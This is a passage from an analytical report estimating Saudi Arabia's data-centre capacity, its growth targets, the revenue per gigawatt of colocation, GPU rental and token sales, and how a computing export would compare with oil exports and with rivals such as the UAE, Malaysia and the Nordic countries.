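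The shortage would also last ten years only if builders kept falling behind, and high prices give them a strong incentive to catch up. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who have already identified sites for more than 9 GW, think SpaceX can build its 13 GW in about a year and a half. At that pace, SpaceX would add the equivalent of the Oxagon campus every two months.

Greenberg Traurig warns that optimistic assumptions about AI demand could lead developers to build too much, leaving electricity users to pay for underused power lines. Telecoms companies made this mistake in the late 1990s, when they laid far more optical fibre than their customers needed. Internet traffic eventually used much of it, but by then several of the companies had gone bankrupt and others had bought their cables cheaply. Nanda could also be right about demand in 2036 and still lose money on a data centre that is half empty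 in 2030.

A glut would probably hurt Saudi Arabia earlier than most countries. During a shortage, customers will accept unfamiliar law and the risk of war to get GPUs at all. Once they can choose, a European company has good reason to give up its Saudi capacity before its Finnish capacity. Long contracts would delay that, which is another reason the difference between a framework and a binding agreement matters.

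Greenberg Traurig suggests tying each new phase of construction to proven demand. DataVolt could do this at Oxagon by starting each building only after customers have signed contracts for most of its capacity. It would then need about four new customers the size of Nebius every year to finish the campus by the mid-2030s.

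## How large the export could become compared with oil and with other countries

If Saudi Arabia reached its capacity target for 2034 and rented every GPU to foreigners, it would earn about $83 billion a year, a little over a third of what it earns from oil exports. More than half of that money would go to imported machines. The kingdom could still rank among the largest exporters of computing power, because most countries use their computing at home. But it is starting from a small base, and its nearest competitor, the UAE, is ahead.

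### How much is running now

Nanda's figure of about 300 MW was already out of date in August 2026. Operating capacity rose from 68 MW in 2021 to 440 MW in 2025 and 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, according to MCIT's *Saudi Arabia Ranks Second Globally in Data Center Market Attractiveness* (2026). Al-Kinani dates the 467 MW to early 2023, which must be a mistake, because Alshehri and colleagues give only 290.5 MW for 2024.

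Nanda probably used an old official number, because the ministry put Saudi capacity at 300 MW in 2025, according to the business news site Sharikat Mubasher. The ministry also said at the time that the kingdom had 86% of the Middle East's capacity. That can't be right, because it would leave less than 50 MW for the rest of the region combined, and the Emirati company Khazna alone has a portfolio of almost 650 MW. Independent counts of Saudi capacity are also lower than the ministry's, such as the 222 MW that Barakat, an analyst at S&P Global, estimated in early 2025.

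Alshehri and colleagues assume that Saudi data centres use 65% of their capacity, which would make the actual load about 300 MW.

Nanda's forecast of 800 MW by 2030 or 2031 also looks too low. The 467 MW already running and the 360 MW first phase at Oxagon add up to 827 MW, without counting anything HUMAIN builds elsewhere. Nanda may have meant only capacity for the local market.

Little of today's capacity is for AI. Alshehri and colleagues note that most Saudi data centres served cloud customers, companies and government offices until 2024, and that the shift to AI began in 2025. The ministry doesn't publish a breakdown. HUMAIN's Nvidia cloud, its AMD machines, an inference centre in Dammam and DataVolt's own sites might add up to 100 MW. If half of that served foreign customers, which is a high assumption, the kingdom would be exporting about 50 MW of computing.

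Some of the largest new sites aren't meant for export. In January 2026 the state unveiled Hexagon, a government data centre in Riyadh with a capacity of up to 480 MW, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia enters global race for hyperscale data centers* (2026). Three months later, the ministry counted less capacity than that in the whole country, so most of Hexagon can't have been running.

### The targets and the growth they need

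The national target for 2030 has more than doubled. Alshehri and colleagues give it as 1.3 GW, and IT Business Net's 2026 press release *Gigawatts Are Announced. Megawatts Must Be Energized* gives it as 1.5 GW. In its August 2026 catalogue, MCIT advertises 3 GW of AI data centres by 2030. Al-Kinani also gives a target of 6.9 GW by 2034. HUMAIN has its own targets of 1.9 GW by 2030 and 6.6 GW by 2034, which Tareq Amin expected to cost about $77 billion, according to the business newsletter EnterpriseAM.

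The growth each target needs is:

Yearly growth = (target ÷ current capacity)^(1 ÷ years) − 1

The table's figures for Saudi Arabia start from 467 MW at the end of March 2026. HUMAIN does not publish its running total, so the table uses an assumed figure of 100 MW for the end of 2026, which is probably too high.

| Target, by the end of the year | Yearly growth needed | Capacity added per year |
|---|---|---|
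| Nanda: 800 MW by 2030 | 12% | 70 MW |
| Kingdom, older target: 1.5 GW by 2030 | 28% | 220 MW |
| Kingdom: 3 GW by 2030 | 48% | 530 MW |
| Kingdom: 6.9 GW by 2034 | 36% | 740 MW |
| HUMAIN: 1.9 GW by 2030 | 109% | 450 MW |
| HUMAIN: 6.6 GW by 2034 | 69% | 810 MW |

Saudi capacity grew by about 60% a year between 2021 and 2025, faster than any of the national targets requires, but high percentage growth is easy from a base of 68 MW. The country added an average of 93 MW a year, and it would have to add almost six times as much each year to reach 3 GW on time. In the first quarter of 2026 it added 27 MW, slightly more than the earlier quarterly average of about 23 MW.

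The targets for 2034 also conflict. If HUMAIN builds 6.6 GW of a national total of 6.9 GW, only 300 MW remains for everyone else, less than was already running in 2026. Oxagon is meant to reach 1.5 GW, and the telecoms subsidiary center3 plans to reach 1 GW by 2030, according to Total Telecom. HUMAIN's figure may include joint projects such as the first building at Oxagon. If it doesn't, the companies' plans add up to far more than the state expects.

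Alshehri and colleagues built three scenarios for 2030. Without a large AI expansion, Saudi capacity reaches 1.05 GW. It reaches 2 GW if developers finish the AI projects that were at the permit stage or in early construction, and 4.1 GW if they finish everything they have announced. Meeting the 3 GW target would therefore require finishing about half of the projects that existed mainly as announcements in 2025.

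### HUMAIN's record against its own dates

HUMAIN had scheduled its first 50 MW for late 2025, according to Alshehri and colleagues. In August 2025, Amin said that data centres in Riyadh and Dammam would open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 MW each (Bloomberg Law, *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026*, 2025).

HUMAIN has not reported anything close to 200 MW in operation. AMD (2026) did not give the size of the systems that went live in August. The next AMD block should start coming online in the second half of 2027, and most of the new Nvidia capacity is also due that year. HUMAIN therefore looks likely to take about two years to deliver what it promised within ten months.

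In August, HUMAIN raised a design-and-build award to the Saudi firm Al-Moammar from 50 to 250 MW, to be built in phases, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *HUMAIN Project Gets a Boost as Al-Moammar Adds 200 MW* (2026). In October, it was still inviting bids for the first 100 MW at its campus east of Riyadh, with an option for another 100 MW, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). With the 100 MW at Oxagon, these projects total 450 to 550 MW if none of them overlap, or a little over a quarter of HUMAIN's 2030 target.

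The rest would have to come largely from the Riyadh campus. MEED Projects' *Humain* (2026) lists the campus's full 6 GW for completion in November 2029, five years before HUMAIN's own deadline for a similar total, and reports zero progress as of May 2026. HUMAIN chose an infrastructure contractor in September on an "early contractor involvement" basis, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). Under that arrangement the builder joins before the design is finished, so the 2029 date is not realistic.

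The country as a whole has done better against its older and smaller target of 1.3 GW by 2030. Growing at a constant percentage rate from 68 MW in 2021, it would have needed about 250 MW at the end of 2025 to be on track, and it had 440 MW. Individual developers have been less reliable. MEED's *Data centre activity soars in Saudi Arabia* reported that in 2022 Quantum Switch Tamasuk, a Saudi developer, planned 300 MW for the ministry by 2026. Three years later Barakat still listed it among the companies planning large sites, so it has probably missed the 2026 date.

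### What a gigawatt earns

Published contracts show roughly what each product earns. In 2025 the American landlord Applied Digital leased 400 MW to the AI cloud CoreWeave for about $11 billion over 15 years, or $1.8 billion per gigawatt per year. Such tenants usually pay for electricity separately. At the Saudi cloud tariff, electricity would add about $0.5 billion, so colocation would earn the kingdom roughly $2.3 billion per gigawatt per year.

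Renting out GPUs earns several times more. Microsoft agreed in 2025 to pay the data-centre company IREN $9.7 billion over five years for GPUs in 200 MW of data centres, which also works out to $9.7 billion per gigawatt per year. OpenAI's reported contract with Oracle, $300 billion over about five years for 4.5 GW, comes to $13.3 billion per gigawatt per year. A figure of $12 billion lies between the two.

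Token revenue is much harder to estimate. HUMAIN and Together AI expect $5 billion a year from 250 MW, equivalent to $20 billion per gigawatt, though their sales will probably include GPU time as well as tokens. An estimate for tokens alone is similar. One gigawatt powers about 500,000 GPUs, which could produce some 31,500 trillion tokens a year at the 2,000 tokens a second assumed earlier. If the seller sells two-thirds of them at $1 per million, it earns $21 billion. At 50 cents per million, it would earn less than a company that rents out the GPUs. OpenAI had annualized revenue of about $20 billion at the end of 2025 on 1.9 GW, or only $10.5 billion per gigawatt, but it also uses its machines for research and to serve free users.

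### Matching oil exports

Official Saudi statistics put oil exports at about $220 billion in 2024. They exceeded $300 billion in 2022, when prices were high, and the war makes 2026 a poor year for comparison. The calculation is:

Gigawatts needed = yearly oil export revenue ÷ yearly revenue per gigawatt

| Product | Revenue per GW | Capacity needed to match $220 billion | Revenue if 6.9 GW served only foreigners |
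|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation | $2.3 billion | 96 GW | $16 billion |
| Rented GPUs | $12 billion | 18 GW | $83 billion |
| Tokens | $20 billion | 11 GW | $138 billion |

Saudi Arabia could not earn as much from renting out data centres as it does from exporting oil. It would need 96 GW of data centres to do so, and the whole world had 112 GW in 2024, according to the S&P Global count that Alshehri and colleagues use.

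With rented GPUs, Saudi Arabia would need 18 GW, which is 39 times what it had in early 2026 and about as much as S&P Global expects the whole world to add each year until 2030. With cooling, that capacity would draw about 23 GW, or 30% of the country's record peak load. If capacity kept growing at the 36% a year that the 2034 target requires, the kingdom would reach 18 GW in 2038, two years after the end of Nanda's forecast.

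A more modest result would still matter to the economy. Using half of the 6.9 GW for GPUs rented to foreigners would bring in about $41 billion a year, roughly what foreign visitors spent in Saudi Arabia in 2024. Current exports, generously guessed at 50 MW, would be worth about $0.6 billion a year even if they were all rented GPUs, which is less than 0.3% of oil exports.

### What stays in the kingdom

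Export revenue overstates how much Saudi Arabia would gain from computing, because so much of it pays for imports. The next table uses the earlier cost model, in which machines cost $6.4 billion per gigawatt per year and the building $0.7 billion. It assumes that Saudi Arabia imports all the machines and 40% of the building's value, mostly transformers and cooling equipment. It also assumes that foreigners supply half of the capital and so take half of the profit and interest. A token seller pays another 20% of its revenue to foreign model developers and sales partners.

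| Billions of dollars per GW per year | Colocation | Rented GPUs | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2.3 | 12.0 | 20.0 |
| Imported equipment | −0.3 | −6.7 | −6.7 |
| Foreign developers and sales partners | 0 | 0 | −4.0 |
| Foreign owners and lenders | −0.5 | −2.2 | −4.2 |
| Kept in Saudi Arabia | 1.5 | 3.1 | 5.1 |

Saudi Arabia keeps nearly all of its oil revenue. Pumping a barrel costs a few dollars, and the state and PIF own more than 97% of Aramco. If the kingdom keeps 90% of its oil export revenue, or about $200 billion, keeping as much from computing would require 39 GW of capacity for selling tokens, 65 GW for renting out GPUs or about 130 GW for colocation. With 6.9 GW of rented GPUs, it would keep about $21 billion, or 11% of what it keeps from oil.

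If Saudis financed everything, with no foreign capital, they would keep $5.3 billion per gigawatt from rented GPUs instead of $3.1 billion. But they would have to invest about $43 billion per gigawatt, or nearly $300 billion for the whole 6.9 GW, which is a third of everything PIF manages.

HUMAIN is still Saudi-owned, with Aramco holding 49%, according to Nexithon Technologies, and PIF holding the rest. But it wants to list its shares in New York, and it has an 11 billion riyal ($2.9 billion) partnership with the American investment firm Blackstone, according to MCIT's *Saudi Arabia Reshapes the Future of the Digital Economy* (2026). The ministry also advertises returns of 16 to 20% to investors in AI data centres. In the table, foreign investors in GPUs receive about 10% a year on their original investment, so the real outflow could be larger.

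Colocation does better relative to the money invested. It leaves $1.5 billion a year on an $11 billion building, or 14%, while renting out GPUs leaves $3.1 billion on $43 billion, or 7%. A country with limited capital and plenty of land could reasonably choose colocation, as DataVolt has at Oxagon, but its export earnings would then be too small to compare with oil's.

### Why computing is a different kind of export

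Oil is profitable for Saudi Arabia because it is scarce and the kingdom has roughly a sixth of the world's proven reserves, which are unusually cheap to extract. Other countries can start exporting computing power more easily than oil, because any country with electricity, money and access to Nvidia's chips can build a data centre. When computing is very profitable, competitors will build more data centres until the profit shrinks.

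The profit margin on computing power is also much thinner than on oil. A gigawatt of rented GPUs costs about $7.7 billion a year at the Saudi cloud tariff, before interest, so a 36% fall in the assumed price of $12 billion would wipe out the profit. The price of oil would have to fall by more than 90% to drop below the cost of pumping it. The rental price of an Nvidia H100 fell by about 75%, from around $8 an hour in early 2023 to closer to $2 two years later. Cheaper new chips may offset such falls for the next buyer, but not for an owner who paid the old price.

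A Saudi oil field can produce for decades, but AI machines last about five years. At $32 billion per gigawatt, maintaining 6.9 GW of capacity would mean importing $44 billion of new machines every year, almost a fifth of the value of all the goods Saudi Arabia imported in 2024. If the kingdom lost its export licences or its customers, this business would shrink within a few years, whereas unsold oil would remain in the ground.

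Saudi Arabia can also influence the oil price by producing less, usually together with other OPEC members, but it would have no such power over the price of computing. If world capacity kept growing after 2030 at the 12% a year that S&P Global forecasts until then, it would reach about 350 GW in 2034, and 6.9 GW would be 2% of that. Alshehri and colleagues cite a much higher estimate of up to 7% by the early 2030s, but it counts only AI capacity and assumes that developers finish every Saudi project.

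AI models are improving quickly, and if they can do more of the work of engineers or scientists, customers may pay much more than $20 billion for the yearly output of a gigawatt. Most of the extra revenue would probably go to the companies that own the best models. A landlord with a 15-year lease would receive none of it until the lease ended, and an AI cloud would gain only if GPUs stayed scarce.

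### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE is also trying to sell computing power to many of the same customers, and it has a head start. Barakat ranked it first in the Middle East by data-centre capacity in September 2025, with Saudi Arabia second. Khazna has a portfolio of almost 650 MW and, according to EnterpriseAM, about 71% of Emirati capacity. If the whole portfolio were running in the UAE, the national total would be about 900 MW. Hancock cites an estimate of 50 watts per person, which gives a lower total of about 550 MW for 11 million people.

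The Emirati plans are also large. G42 is building the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, and work on the first gigawatt had begun by 2025, according to Alshehri and colleagues. Dayanand reports in *Khazna to add 1 GW data centre capacity across key markets* that Khazna wants to add more than 1 GW by 2030, though some of that will be in Italy and Saudi Arabia. Any Khazna data centre in Saudi Arabia would add to Saudi exports, but its profits would go to Abu Dhabi.

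Access to chips is the UAE's biggest advantage. Hancock reports that the United States has moved the UAE into a more trusted export group, A:5, which lets G42 buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027 as long as its structure stays the same. Saudi Arabia doesn't have that status. G42 has held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Experts told Hancock that this could secure G42's supply of chips for longer. A sale would let the UAE export more computing, but the country would keep less of the profit.

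The UAE also has ways to supply power at night, when solar panels produce none. Its nuclear reactors already run day and night, and Abu Dhabi is building a plant with 5.2 GW of solar panels and 19 GWh of batteries, meant to supply 1 GW around the clock from 2027. Because the UAE has less than a third of Saudi Arabia's population, it needs less computing at home and can export a larger share of the computing capacity it builds.

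Saudi Arabia has more land, cheaper solar power and a coast much further from Iran. That coast's distance from Iran may be the most valuable advantage if the war has permanently frightened customers away from the Gulf coast. But customers in the United States or Japan may not distinguish between the two countries' risks.

### The other rivals

The American and Chinese figures in the table come from S&P Global's data, which Alshehri and colleagues use. These figures include server rooms that companies run for their own use, so they are too high to compare directly with the other rows. The figures for Malaysia, India and the Nordic countries are rough industry estimates.

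| Country | Running | Planned | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39 GW (2024) | 90 GW by 2030 | Domestic, with large foreign sales |
| China | 29 GW (2024) | 55 GW by 2030 | Mostly domestic |
| Nordic countries | About 2 GW | Several more GW | Largely foreign |
| India | About 1.5 GW | About 8 GW by 2030 | Mostly domestic |
| Malaysia | About 1 GW | About 5 GW | Largely foreign |
| UAE | 0.55 to 0.9 GW | 5 GW campus and others | Domestic and foreign |
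| Saudi Arabia | 0.47 GW | 3 GW by 2030, 6.9 GW by 2034 | Mostly domestic |

Trade statistics usually combine computing power with software and other computer services, so foreign sales are hard to measure in any of these countries. The United States is almost certainly the largest exporter, since foreigners use American AI models and clouds that run partly on machines in the United States. If a tenth of the country's planned capacity served foreigners, it would export 9 GW, more than Saudi Arabia's entire target for 2034. China has far more capacity than it sells abroad, and many foreign customers distrust it. But Chinese developers sell tokens to foreigners at very low prices, and a Saudi token seller would have to compete with them.

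Malaysia is the best example of a country that became an exporter quickly. Its southern state of Johor had almost no large data centres in 2020. Then Singapore ran short of land and power, and developers moved across the border to serve the same customers. Chinese technology companies are among the main tenants, so Malaysia could lose more business than Saudi Arabia under the American rule of November 2026 on remote access.

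The Nordic countries are the strongest competitors for Nanda's European business. They have cheap hydroelectric or wind power and a cold climate. Sweden, Finland and Denmark are in the EU, and Norway and Iceland apply the same privacy law, so a Berlin firm can send its customers' data to any of them without the legal work needed to send it to Saudi Arabia.

India needs most of its computing for its own 1.4 billion people, but it is also bidding directly for the export business. In its 2026 budget, the government offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell from Indian data centres to customers outside India. India also has far more engineers than Saudi Arabia.

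Ireland and Singapore, which already serve many foreign users, each have more than 1 GW of data centres. Both are short of grid capacity or land, so newcomers will probably overtake them.

### Where Saudi Arabia would rank in 2034 to 2036

The export estimates below exclude the 1.9 GW that Saudi Arabia would need for itself if it used as much computing power per person as the United States does today. Its own demand could well be higher by 2034. The ranks are rough judgements that assume rival countries build most of what they plan.

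| Saudi outcome | Capacity at the end of 2034 | Left for export | Likely rank among exporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target met | 6.9 GW | 5 GW | 2nd to 4th |
| Target half met | 3.5 GW | 1.6 GW | 5th to 10th |
| Everything takes twice as long | 1.8 GW | None | Outside the top ten |

If the kingdom met its target, it would match a completed Emirati campus and probably exceed Malaysia. Nanda's forecast would then be right by any reasonable standard. If it reached half its target, it would be a mid-sized exporter, and whether it was "one of the largest" would depend on how many countries that phrase includes. If its rivals also built only half of what they plan, Saudi Arabia would rank about fifth.

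The last row assumes the whole country builds as slowly as HUMAIN, which is taking at least twice as long as it promised to deliver its first 200 MW. Saudi capacity would then reach 1.8 GW at the end of 2034 and 2.4 GW two years later, and home demand would absorb most of it. This may be too pessimistic, because first projects often run late while a new company hires staff and waits for licences. HUMAIN's delay could instead stay fixed at about a year. A delay of 18 months would put the 6.9 GW in the middle of 2036, still within Nanda's ten years.

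These ranks are by capacity, and a ranking by revenue would look different. Five gigawatts of colocation would earn Saudi Arabia about $11.5 billion a year, while a rival that owned and rented out a single gigawatt of GPUs would earn $12 billion.
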